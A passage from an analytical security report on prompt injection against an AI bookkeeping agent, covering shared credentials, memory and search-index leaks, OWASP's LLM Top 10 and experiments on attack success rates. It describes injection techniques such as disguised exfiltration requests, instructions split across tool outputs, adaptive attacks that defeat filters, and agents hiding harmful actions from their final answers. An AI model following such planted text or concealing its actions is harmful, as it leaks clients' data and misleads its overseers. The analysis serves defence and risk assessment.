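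When $Np$ is small, $1-(1-p)^N$ is close to $Np$, so the average under a shared credential is close to $N^2p$. Each new client adds records that an attack can expose and another place where an attack can start. If the firm grows from 40 clients to 80, the average rises from 7.3 to 26.4 with a shared credential, but only from 0.2 to 0.4 with separate ones.

A more resistant model reduces the expected loss in both designs, but the shared credential still exposes more clients. If the firm switches to a model that is ten times as resistant, $p$ falls to 0.05% and the shared credential exposes about 0.8 clients on average. This is a large improvement, but keeping the old model and separating the credentials would reduce the average to 0.2.

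Clients also differ in how much hostile text they pass on. Suppose 39 clients have a risk of 0.1% each, while a 40th forwards everything and has a risk of 5%. With separate credentials, each careful client's risk stays at 0.1%, but with a shared credential every client's risk is 8.6%, mostly because of the 40th client.

These figures count a client as exposed if the attack could have opened its records, even if the attacker had no interest in them. The pot supplier, for example, wants to know about pots and may not care about the plumber's payroll. If only one working instruction in ten reaches beyond the client it came through, the average number of clients exposed under the shared credential drops from 7.3 to about 1.0. This is probably the most important adjustment, and it still leaves the shared design about five times worse. An attacker who does want other clients' records doesn't need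 a list of the firm's clients, because they can plant a note requesting every ledger the agent can open.

### When the two designs lose the same on average

The calculation assumes that attacks on different clients are independent, but they may not be. For example, a software company that invoices all 40 clients could put the same note on every invoice. In the extreme case, there is a 0.5% chance that one text works on all the clients at once, and otherwise nothing happens. Shared and separate credentials then both expose all 40 clients with a probability of 0.5%, an average of 0.2 clients, so separating the credentials does not reduce the expected loss.

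There is evidence for some dependence of this kind. The competitors in the public test found attack strategies that worked across several tasks and model families, and attacks that beat the most resistant models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time. Since the firm uses the same model for every client, a text that works on one ticket has a good chance of working on the next. But the text must first reach the other clients' tickets, and a note on the pot supplier's statement reaches only businesses that buy pots.

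Results for repeated attacks also show that assuming independence can be misleading. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's attack success rates for that model as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Attacks evidently succeed early in some cases and fail repeatedly in others.

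Most of the difference remains when the risks are partly dependent. If half of each client's 0.5% risk comes from a text that works on all clients at once and the other half is independent, the shared credential exposes about 3.9 clients on average, against 0.2 for separate ones. For a given set of risks, a shared credential always exposes at least as many clients on average as separate ones. The average for separate credentials is the sum of the individual risks, however they are related, while the shared credential exposes all 40 clients whenever an attack through any one of them succeeds.

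Sharing one credential does not increase the expected loss from plain theft if each credential is equally likely to be stolen. *Delegation Without Trust* lists theft as a separate threat, in which an attacker copies a credential and uses it elsewhere, without needing to influence the agent. Suppose each credential has a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a year. One shared credential gives a 0.5% chance of losing 40 clients' data, and 40 separate credentials each give a 0.5% chance of losing one client's. The expected number of clients affected is 0.2 a year in both designs.

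The number of clients affected varies more with a shared credential, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 against 0.45 for separate credentials. A firm with separate credentials is much more likely to suffer some theft (18% against 0.5%), but the theft will almost always affect one or two clients rather than all 40. A small firm could survive that more easily than a theft affecting every client. The comparison also assumes that a thief takes credentials one at a time. Separating them achieves little if the firm keeps all 40 in one place and a thief gets in.

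Replacing 40 credentials with one gives thieves 39 fewer targets, which offsets the larger loss if that one is stolen. Prompt injection has no such offset, because it arrives through client content, and the agent still handles the same tickets, statements and suppliers. Every client remains an entry point, and an injection through any of them can now reach all the others.

### Sharing a session, a memory or a search index

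A firm that gives each client a separate credential can still mix their data. The credential determines which records the agent can fetch, but it does not control records already in the context window or records loaded there from a store the agent uses for every client.

A shared session is a single run in which the agent handles several clients in one context window. If the agent processes the morning's tickets this way, it might open client 18's ledger with client 18's credential and then read the garden centre's statement. An instruction in the pot supplier's note could then make the agent reveal client 18's figures without using a credential, because they are already in its context window. In the expected-loss calculation, a session that covers eight clients is much like a credential for eight, except that the note can expose only the records the agent loads. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues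 (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, warn of similar contamination in systems that keep shared state from one session to the next.

A shared memory can spread the harm over time. If the agent has saved the pot supplier's instruction as a rule, it could apply that rule to all 40 clients over a few weeks, even though each credential opens only one ledger. In the worst case, the firm's average returns to 7.3 despite the separate credentials. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites research in which malicious text spread more readily among agents with a shared memory than among agents with independent memories.

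Memories can also leak without an attacker. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study with synthetic users in which a search of pooled memories returned entries that belonged to someone else. Either dividing the store by user or checking who owned each entry prevented this. Some sharing is useful, since a lesson about reading a bank's statement format applies to every client who uses that bank. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a memory that shares reusable experience between users and keeps personal preferences separate. For a bookkeeping firm, the difficulty would be keeping planted rules out of the shared experience.

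A search index is a catalogue of documents that software builds so an agent can find relevant passages. If the firm indexes all 40 clients' files together, a search for the garden centre's delivery terms might return a passage from another client's contract. The accounting system never receives a request, so its check on the credential doesn't apply. The pot supplier's note, with its planted text, may also turn up in a search for a different client. *Securing the Agent* (2026) measures leaks between clients as the share of searches aimed at another tenant's documents that return at least one unauthorised passage.

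Sharing can be harder to find than this. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least common mechanism, is to minimise the machinery that several users share and depend on. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a case reported by the security company Check Point. ChatGPT ran code for different accounts in separate containers that couldn't communicate directly, but all of them could reach one internal service for installing software, where a container could attach notes to an item and any other container could read them. The researchers left instructions there from one account, then used a prompt to get a second account's agent to look for them. Using only its own user's credential, that agent retrieved email from the user's Gmail and left it where the first account could collect it. OpenAI has since closed this route.

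## How OWASP classifies and ranks prompt injection

A firm looking for outside guidance on planted text or shared credentials will probably come across OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, the list that contains LLM01. It covers the two problems in separate entries, several of which got new numbers in August 2026.

### The list and its editions

OWASP's top ten list for language models follows the same pattern as its original list for web applications. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, each entry describes a risk, gives attack scenarios and suggests mitigations. Bugcrowd, a security-testing company, explains that applications built on language models fail in ways that older security tests don't cover. OWASP wants the list to help developers and security staff decide what to work on first.

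OWASP (2024) dates version 1.0 of its list to 1 August 2023, a minor revision to October 2023, and the 2025 edition to 18 November 2024. The 2026 edition followed in early August 2026. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a close reading on a Taiwanese developers' site, reports that on 5 August one page of the official website had the 2026 edition while the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest.

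LLM01 has meant prompt injection in every edition, but some other numbers have changed meaning. LLM08 was Excessive Agency in the 2023 list, as course material from Loyola Marymount University shows. It became Vector and Embedding Weaknesses in 2025 and Hidden Context Exposure in 2026. If a client's security questionnaire refers to "LLM08" without naming an edition, it could mean any of these three risks.

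### LLM01 from 2023 to 2026

CrowdStrike, a security company, summarises LLM01 in the 2023 list as the use of crafted input to influence or override a model's intended behaviour, which implies an attacker. In the 2025 edition, OWASP says the vulnerability occurs when "user prompts alter the LLM's behavior or output in unintended ways", which requires no attacker. The phrase "user prompts" is a little misleading, because the entry also covers indirect injection.

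Both forms can happen by accident. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written by AI. An applicant unaware of the instruction gives the advertisement to a model while improving a résumé, and triggers the check. A supplier could cause a similar accident at the bookkeeping firm by printing "copy our accounts team on all correspondence about this statement" on an invoice, without thinking of AI agents. NIST's definition describes an attack, so it would exclude this case, though the result for the garden centre could be the same.

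The 2025 entry recommends seven measures:

1. Use the system prompt to restrict the model's role, and tell it to ignore attempts to change its instructions.
2. Specify an output format and check it with ordinary software.
3. Filter what goes into the model and what comes out.
4. Give the application the least privilege it needs.
5. Require a person's approval for high-risk actions.
6. Separate external content and label it as untrusted.
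7. Test the system by attacking it.

These measures depend on the model to very different degrees. The system prompt and the labels work only if the model respects them, and the experiments on role tags give reason to doubt that it always will. A format check works even after the supplier's note has misled the model. If the firm's software accepts only a payment date and an amount, the agent can't add a list of purchases to the reply. Least privilege and human approval also limit the damage after an injection succeeds. OWASP presents none of the seven as a cure and says it is unclear whether fool-proof prevention exists.

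The 2026 edition expands the entry's coverage of cross-modal attacks, persistence in memory and the damage that agents can do, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from the security company Invicti. In a cross-modal attack, the instruction is in an image, a recording or a video instead of written text. The 2025 edition already included a scenario with an instruction hidden in an image, so this change is mostly one of emphasis. The addition on memory matters more to the bookkeeping firm, because a planted note can outlast the ticket it came with.

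OWASP also changed its main advice. The project's leaders now tell developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when somebody fools the model. Dave Hayes, of the identity-software company FusionAuth, told the security company ReversingLabs that the previous edition still offered some hope that a model could resist prompt injection. This seems a bit unfair, since that edition, from 2025, already questioned whether prevention could be complete. But it listed least privilege fourth among seven measures, whereas all ten entries are now based on limiting the damage.

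### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

For earlier editions, hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks mattered most. For the 2026 edition, the project's leaders also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. They built software classifiers to categorise the records, and 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to be categorised. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for the rest.

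Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years the project had enough data to influence the result. The leaders still gave the vote most of the weight because, as they said in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), "one noisy year of data" shouldn't overturn the judgement of people who do the work.

Sensitive Information Disclosure stayed second, with similar rankings in the vote and the incident record. Both also indicated that agents were causing a growing share of the damage, and Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third. The two rankings differed most on Misinformation, which voters placed near the bottom but which ranked near the top by incidents. It moved from ninth to seventh. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have fallen outside the top ten.

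The weights alone don't fully explain why it stayed first. Suppose OWASP had taken a weighted average of each risk's position in the vote and its position by incidents. Prompt injection, first in the vote and 11th at best by incidents, would have scored at least

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5.$$

A risk that ranked second in both the vote and the evidence would have scored 2 and taken first place. Sensitive Information Disclosure may well have ranked second in both. The calculation therefore presumably used something other than rankings, such as the size of each risk's lead in the vote, or the leaders applied their own judgement. The leaders told ReversingLabs that a wide gap between the vote and the evidence could move an entry by a tier, which suggests a fairly coarse adjustment.

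In either case, prompt injection ranks first because of the vote. The vote is evidence because practitioners see attacks and near misses that their employers never publish. But voters have also read the earlier lists, which put prompt injection first each time, so the three results are not independent. Some voters may also have a commercial interest. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, notes that Wilson co-led the list and is an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and advises reading his arguments with both roles in mind. Other security companies sponsor the project, according to its own announcement (OWASP, 2026).

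### Why the databases contain so few injections

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Security teams work hard to block prompt injection, so few clean examples reach a public database, and the count makes the risk look smaller than it is. Invicti takes the low count as a sign that the defences work.

This could be true of large software vendors, which have promptly blocked most of the routes that researchers reported to them. It is weaker as a general explanation, because companies also work hard to keep sensitive data from leaking, yet leaks rank high in both the incident record and the vote. Effort alone therefore doesn't keep a risk out of the databases. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If he is right, many injections should be getting past the models, and something else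 must be stopping them. Restrictions on what agents can do are the obvious candidate, but the same incident data helped Excessive Agency climb to third place, which suggests that many agents don't have such restrictions.

A proper test would compare organisations with strong defences to similar ones without them, or track the count over several years as defences spread. OWASP's pooled data for a single edition doesn't allow either comparison. That strong defences keep the count low is therefore still a reasonable guess, and at least three other explanations also fit.

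**The databases may record the result of an attack and not its cause.** Eric and DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) both describe a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges the ten risks in three rings. The outer ring holds the ways into a system, which are Prompt Injection, Supply Chain, and Data and Model Poisoning. The middle ring holds risks that amplify an attack, including Excessive Agency. The centre holds the impacts, which are Sensitive Information Disclosure, Misinformation, and Unbounded Consumption (runaway use of computing resources).

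A single attack can pass through all three rings. If the pot supplier's note made the bookkeeping agent send out the plumber's payroll, a database of harms would probably record a payroll leak, and a vulnerability database might record an account with too much access. Neither record would need to mention the note, and a classifier can only use what the record contains. DCOD's example under Excessive Agency is an assistant in the coding tool Cursor that exposed entire databases held with a service called Supabase. DCOD attributes this to the assistant's use of an administrator account with no limits on its scope. A classifier would have no reason to label a record written in those terms as prompt injection, even if injected text had triggered the exposure.

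OWASP's results fit this explanation fairly well. Sensitive Information Disclosure and Misinformation are both impacts, and both rank high in the incident record, while prompt injection is an entry point and barely appears there. The other two entry points, Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning, offer no further support. Each fell one place in 2026, but Excessive Agency moving above them is enough to explain that.

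**Victims may not notice.** An agent that follows a planted instruction uses a valid credential to make a valid request. The lookup would resemble hundreds of others in the bookkeeping firm's logs, and the data would leave in an ordinary reply. People are more likely to notice a wrong answer or an enormous computing bill. Even a firm that does notice may have no reason to report the attack to a vulnerability database, since these mostly collect flaws in software products, not break-ins at the companies that use them. This explanation is very hard to test with public records, since they don't include attacks that nobody noticed.

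**Attackers may have easier routes.** DCOD describes an unofficial software package, postmark-mcp, that connected AI applications to an email service and secretly added a blind-copy address to outgoing messages. It intercepted email from about 300 organisations. The attack didn't depend on manipulating a model, and it worked on every message. Attackers with such options have little reason to experiment with notes on supplier statements. If that is the main explanation, the low count is accurate for now, but it reflects what attackers prefer and is weak evidence of how well agents would resist.

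All four explanations could be partly true. The one about how databases file incidents seems the strongest, because it follows from OWASP's diagram and requires no assumptions about attackers' or defenders' skill. Both that explanation and the one that victims don't notice imply that successful injections are undercounted. If good defences explain the low count, successful attacks really are rare, but mostly at organisations that have paid for those defences. A small bookkeeping firm can't assume that it would stop attacks as often as they do.

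### Which entries cover a shared credential

LLM01 defines prompt injection as text that changes a model's behaviour, regardless of whose records the agent can open. The 2025 entry says an injection's severity depends on the business context and on how much agency the developer gave the model, but only one of its seven measures, least privilege, deals with credentials.

The bookkeeping firm could follow that measure and still use one account for 40 clients. OWASP advises developers to give the application its own access tokens, keep them in the surrounding code and away from the model, and restrict access to the minimum necessary for the model's intended operations. The firm's service account belongs to the application, is read-only, and is never handled by the model. Since the agent's intended operations include answering tickets from all 40 clients, access to all 40 ledgers is arguably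 the minimum. To narrow that access, the firm itself has to apply the minimum to each ticket, which requires only one client's ledger.

The combined risk therefore falls under several entries:

| Entry | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | The corresponding problem at the bookkeeping firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | A supplier's note changes what the agent does |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | LLM02 | One client's payroll reaches somebody else |
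| Excessive Agency | LLM06 | LLM03 | One account opens all 40 ledgers |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 | LLM09 | A search across all clients' files returns the wrong client's contract |
| Improper Output Handling | LLM05 | LLM10 | A remote picture in a draft carries data out |

Excessive Agency is the closest match for the credential itself. OWASP gives it three main causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The bookkeeping agent's problem is mainly excessive permissions. Hayes says of credentials in general that if a fooled agent can open only one record, what would have been a breach is only a log entry.

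According to Constantin, Wilson's advice includes running the agent's requests under the user's own limited identity. This would work well in a company where each employee may see only certain files, but not at a bookkeeping firm where one employee can open all 40 ledgers.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with Excessive Agency's new position. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs agency to find and repair its own faults, and that restricting that agency for safety could make the system less secure. He would prefer better ways to detect failures quickly and correct their causes. This is a serious objection to removing an agent's tools or requiring approval for everything it does. It is a much weaker objection to separate credentials, because an agent that can open only the garden centre's ledger can investigate the garden centre's ticket as freely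 as before.

Vector and Embedding Weaknesses covers search indexes. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so that software can find similar ones. SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with the OWASP project, notes that when several customers share such a system, an attacker may be able to infer what is in another customer's documents even if the system checks who is logged in. Eric says the main remedy in the 2026 entry is an index that takes permissions into account, with detailed control over who can retrieve what.

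OWASP also publishes a separate list for agents. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* says the agentic list was published on 9 December 2025. Both lists are dated 2026, so "the OWASP 2026 list" can refer to either. According to the project's leaders, the LLM list covers a model that is a component inside an application, and the agentic list covers a model that acts on other systems, with tools and memory. The two overlap, because LLM01:2026 now includes the damage that agents can do, and the Excessive Agency entry refers readers to the agentic list.

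By that test, the bookkeeping agent is an actor, since it chooses which records to look up. Two agentic entries apply to it most directly. The entry on goal hijacking applies to the pot supplier's note, which replaces the task of answering a question about March with one the supplier chose. The entry on identity applies to the service account, because it concerns the authority an agent acts under. A firm that reads only the entry on goal hijacking might spend its whole budget on detecting planted text and leave the service account unchanged.

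### What a rank can't tell a firm

OWASP's ranking orders risks without giving their probabilities. It puts prompt injection first but doesn't show how far ahead of second place it is, or how many firms suffer a successful attack in a year. The bookkeeping firm therefore can't get a value for $p$ from the ranking to calculate its expected loss.

An entry can also fall in rank while the risk it describes grows. Improper Output Handling dropped from fifth to last in 2026, and that edition expanded its scope to include programs that automatically load external resources named in a model's output, such as remote images. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP security project, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because those above it became more urgent, not because handling a model's output had become safe.

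Working down the list from LLM01 is therefore a poor plan for most firms. Eric uses OWASP's diagram to suggest a more useful approach, deciding first which impact would be worst for the system and then working outwards from there. For a firm that holds payroll records and bank details, that impact is disclosure, so one of the early things to check is how many clients' data a single credential can access.

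The list isn't a certification either. OWASP describes the 2025 edition as general information, and its website offers the material without any warranty of accuracy. An appendix to the 2026 edition maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including NIST's framework for managing AI risk. This can help an auditor find related requirements, but it doesn't establish that a product meets them. A software supplier that claims to comply with the OWASP Top 10 is therefore describing its own assessment or one it paid for. A client could ask which edition the supplier used and whether the agent's credential gives access to any other customer's data.

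## Controlled experiments on planted instructions

Unlike OWASP's ranking, laboratory experiments can measure how often attacks succeed, since researchers write the planted text, choose the model and know what the agent should have done. Success rates range from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same model, because small differences between tests have large effects.

### How researchers build a test

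Many tests share the design of AgentDojo, a collection of 629 test cases that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Each test gives an agent some tools and a task from an honest user. One of the tools returns material containing a planted instruction to do a second task that the user never requested. A rule written in advance determines whether the attack succeeded, and a separate check determines whether the agent finished the user's task.

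For the bookkeeping firm, the user's task would be to answer the garden centre's question about March, and the planted instruction would be the note on the supplier's statement. The attack might count as successful if the draft reply contained purchase records or an extra recipient, both of which ordinary software can check for. Without the measure of usefulness, a defence that made the agent refuse every ticket would look perfect, because nothing would leak.

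Researchers define a successful attack differently, and this changes the figures a good deal. Rahman and Kim tested whether an agent would leak a dummy secret, running each trial once with a clean web page and once with a poisoned one. They counted an attack only if the agent leaked the secret in the second run but not the first, which excluded leaks that would have happened anyway. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, most attacks had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the harmful thing in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those, which gives the published rate of 8.5%.

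The stricter rule suits a firm whose employee reads every draft, since she might notice an attack that the agent mentions. It understates the danger from data that leaves before she reads the draft.

### The same leak in different words

Rahman and Kim tried ten kinds of openly worded attack on GPT-4o, 20 times each, and it never leaked the secret in those 200 trials. They then tried eight pages with the same goal. One was a plain baseline, and the others presented the secret as a routine part of the job or made the destination look trustworthy. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of these trials, and in every trial for two of the wordings. Four of the other five models also leaked much more often on the second set. The largest change was in Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, whose leak rate rose from 22% to 86%.

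The disguises' success depended on their wording. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of one of the two strongest disguises, and their success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. They calculated that an attacker who tries three of these wordings has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

That figure assumes the attacker already has a disguise that works. Paraphrases of the other strong disguise succeeded only 14% of the time on average, and 13 new disguises the researchers wrote from scratch failed in all 130 trials. It seems to be hard to find a working disguise but easy to vary one. If working disguises were circulating, the pot supplier could copy one and wouldn't need much skill.

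GPT-4o is an old model, and the test agent took only one step, so the percentages aren't a reliable guide to current products. The more durable finding is that a model can resist every attack on one list and fail badly on a reworded list with the same goal.

### Leaks through cooperating agents

Access control doesn't necessarily stop a planted instruction, because the instruction can remain in place until someone with access uses the system. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinating agent passed questions to a database agent and could ask another agent to send email. The database had a public table and a private table of employees' Social Security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only when working for a privileged user.

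The attacker could write to the public table but could not access the private one. When a privileged user asked an ordinary question, such as which department somebody worked in, the database agent read the planted text along with the answer. In a successful attack, it then retrieved the private numbers and passed them to the coordinator with a request to forward them, and the email agent sent them out. The access control worked as designed throughout. The bookkeeping firm's employees are privileged users in the same sense.

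The researchers ran 3,000 trials on each of five models. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once in every 4 to 9 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in every 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in every 17 to 56. These rates depended on the database and on how much the attacker knew about it. o4-mini leaked the numbers once in all its trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. An attacker who didn't know how the database was laid out needed two to three times as many queries against GPT-4.1, but only slightly more against Gemini.

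Claude Sonnet 4 had leaked nothing in the original test, but it did leak when the test was changed. In a version without the email agent, the planted text directed the system to copy the private numbers into the public table, and Claude did so about once in every 78 to 500 queries. Naik and colleagues guess that Claude did better in the email version because its developer had trained it to be wary of suspicious email addresses. When Claude was the coordinator and GPT-4.1-mini filled the other roles, the system leaked about once in every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that obscured its purpose, so Claude never received the suspicious original. A firm that uses a cheap model to read attachments to save money could therefore lose much of the protection it pays for in the model that drafts replies.

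### Attackers who practise

A real attacker can revise a failed attack and try again. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *Divide and Inject*. Their attack splits an instruction into fragments and scatters them through a long stretch of ordinary text, along with a cue to put them together. A second model rewrites the fragments based on the agent's response, for up to 129 runs against the same agent.

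The researchers tested seven models in simulated email, GitHub and Slack, with 81 combinations of user task and attacker's goal for each model. With about 8,000 tokens of surrounding text, the attack eventually succeeded in 61.4% of combinations on average. A similar search that kept the instruction in one piece succeeded in 32.8%, and fragments without any rewriting succeeded in only 5.1%. The attack's success rate ranged from 8.6% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 91.4% for Gemma 4. Agents still completed the user's own task in about half of all cases, so an employee may still get her answer when an attack succeeds.

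These percentages count a combination as a success if any of up to 129 runs worked, so they are not success rates per attempt. The pot supplier can't observe the bookkeeping firm's agent, so it couldn't run such a search on that agent directly. But if the firm uses a commercially available product, anyone can practise on a copy.

Lee and colleagues also spread the fragments over separate tool outputs, with some repetition and an extra prompt to help the agent connect them. The average success rate was 47.6% with the longest surrounding text, though GPT-5.6-Luna resisted every attempt. They didn't test filters, but the result is a problem for any filter that inspects one document at a time, because if half the instruction is on a statement and half is in an email, neither file contains a complete command.

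In the public competition, people competed for a total of $40,000 in prizes. They could test a text, read the agent's response and revise the text before submitting it for judging, so the competition measured what people could do with practice. Attacks had the lowest success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, but at least one worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least one worked in all 37. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

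The organisers also compared each model's resistance with its score on a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was weak and not statistically significant, so a firm can't assume that the most capable model is the most resistant. Within Anthropic's Claude family and Amazon's Nova family, however, the more capable models were more resistant.

Gray Swan, which ran the competition, had held an earlier one in March and April 2025. That one used simulated tools and allowed both direct and indirect attacks, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds of the newer competition up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week bounty for indirect injections against production agent software, which it calls the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far. Reflection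 is one of the sponsors.

### Warnings, training and filters

Developers usually test a defence against a list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, using attacks that could adapt to each one. A program generated attacks, scored the results and improved the best ones. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests, but in this study more than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the 12. Some of the 12 protect against jailbreaking, and the table covers only defences against prompt injection.

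| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text and tells the model which to follow | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate program screens text for attacks | Above 90% |
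| PIGuard | A separate program screens text for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign had let through 2%. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching resemble OWASP's advice on system prompts and labels. Prompt sandwiching failed partly because the adapted attacks presented the harmful action as a step that the user's task required. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much once the model treats the action as part of it.

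Unlike a supplier, the attackers in these experiments had plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The high success rates therefore show what a determined attacker can eventually achieve, not what happens with a typical invoice. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. Human attackers did better than automated ones. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded in every scenario.

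Later experiments give similar results. When Rahman and Kim wrote a confidentiality rule that banned passing on the secret "in any form", GPT-4o leaked it in none of 120 trials. When they removed that phrase and kept only a list of banned actions, it leaked the secret in 48.8% of trials. A small model trained with SecAlign, an earlier version of the method in the table, leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials with disguised attacks, although it blocked a standard attack of the kind it was trained on in all 20 trials.

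A second model, used only to look for attempts to extract a secret, worked better. It flagged all 80 disguised pages and no clean ones. But its instructions named the behaviours to look for, and nobody tested it on pages written to evade it, which is how the filters in the earlier study were defeated. Two other defences reduced leaks to zero or nearly zero without recognising attacks, by restricting where data could go or which part of the system held it.

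Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, tested defences on three real agent platforms with simulated Google services. One platform has an input filter that uses a separate model to look for planted instructions. Averaged over five models, attacks in the categories the filter covers succeeded only 6 percentage points less often on that platform than on the basic one.

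The same platform has several other protections, and their combined effect depended on the model. For GPT-5.4, the success rate of planted instructions fell from 61% to 26%, while for Gemini 3.1 Pro it rose from 58% to 71%. A firm that adds protections would have to test them with the model it uses.

### A low rate over many attempts

The formula used earlier for clients also applies to attempts. If each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success is

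$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Suppose the pot supplier prints its note on each monthly statement, and each copy has a 0.5% chance of working, the rate for the most resistant model in the competition. Over a year, the chance of at least one success is about 5.8%, close to the one in twenty assumed earlier for the firm with 40 clients. If four of those clients each have such a supplier, that chance rises to about 21%.

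Naik and colleagues make the same point with a rate of one leak in 500 queries, which they say could expose a 100-person company's data within five days. This assumes that each person makes one query per day and that every query brings up the planted text. Even then, the chance of a leak by the fifth day is about 63%, because 500 queries is only the average number needed and a leak can take longer.

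Real attempts are not independent, as Gray Swan's results for repeated attacks showed. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in the competition, and at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. If each attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success and competitors had spread them evenly, that number should have been about 30. Evidently some scenarios were much easier to attack than others, although competitors also didn't spread their effort evenly.

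The firm's risk depends on whether the attempts repeat one situation or cover many. Suppose a note works 5% of the time on one in ten types of ticket and never on the rest, for an average of 0.5%. A supplier who sends it 100 times with the same type of ticket has about a 10% chance of at least one success, because the note never works on nine in ten types. If 100 suppliers each send it once with unrelated tickets, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%. A firm with many clients is closer to the second case.

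Developers' own figures need the same care. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% if each scenario counts as one trial. Gray Swan's 2.0% attack success rate for the same model after 15 attempts would be about 0.13% per attempt if the attempts were independent.

Two tests of the same model can also give very different results. Gray Swan's single-attempt attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% in the test reported by The Decoder and 0.5% in the public competition, a roughly ninefold difference. Part of the difference is probably because the competition's rate includes every exploratory attempt and counts most attacks as successful only if the agent hid them. A firm comparing two suppliers' published rates should first check that they come from the same test.

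### Where the tests differ from a working firm

Some features of these experiments make attacks look easier than they are. Competitors could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. The organisers call their rates an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn. They also switched off extended reasoning for most models, which may have made some of them weaker. Finished products can also be harder to attack than the models inside them. Rahman and Kim recorded no successful attacks on ChatGPT, but they ran only 48 trials, and their result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7.4%.

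Other features can make models look safer than they are. Developers train against fixed lists of attacks, so a low score on one may not hold for attacks with new wording. Gray Swan shares successful attacks with the models' developers, so later models may do better partly because they have trained on similar texts. It plans new scenarios for each round to limit this. The developers also help to run and pay for the competition, and some of their staff helped write up its results. Competitors didn't know which model they were attacking, which removes one source of bias.

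Simulated tools can miss failures that depend on the surrounding software. Most earlier tests, including AgentDojo, ran a real model inside a program that the researchers had written. Niu and colleagues used the platforms' own software partly for this reason, which also let them test what happens after a restart. Chu's survey of 116 papers up to April 2026 had found no benchmark for attacks that build up from one session to the next. Niu and colleagues test some attacks of this kind, with 60 tasks in which an attack alters the agent's saved memory or settings. The attacks' success rate ranged from 10% to 80%, depending on the model and platform.

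None of these experiments varied the number of clients behind one credential. Niu and colleagues list the use of a single set of credentials for all outgoing calls as a weakness of current platforms, but each of their test agents serves one user. Naik and colleagues used one company's database. A direct test would give the same agent the same tickets and planted notes, with a credential that opens the records of one client, then eight, then 40, and count the clients whose data leaked each time. The credential limits how many clients can be affected, but a test is needed to measure how often an agent that has followed a planted note in one client's ticket goes on to open other clients' records.

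## Demonstrated attacks through tickets, documents, repositories and email

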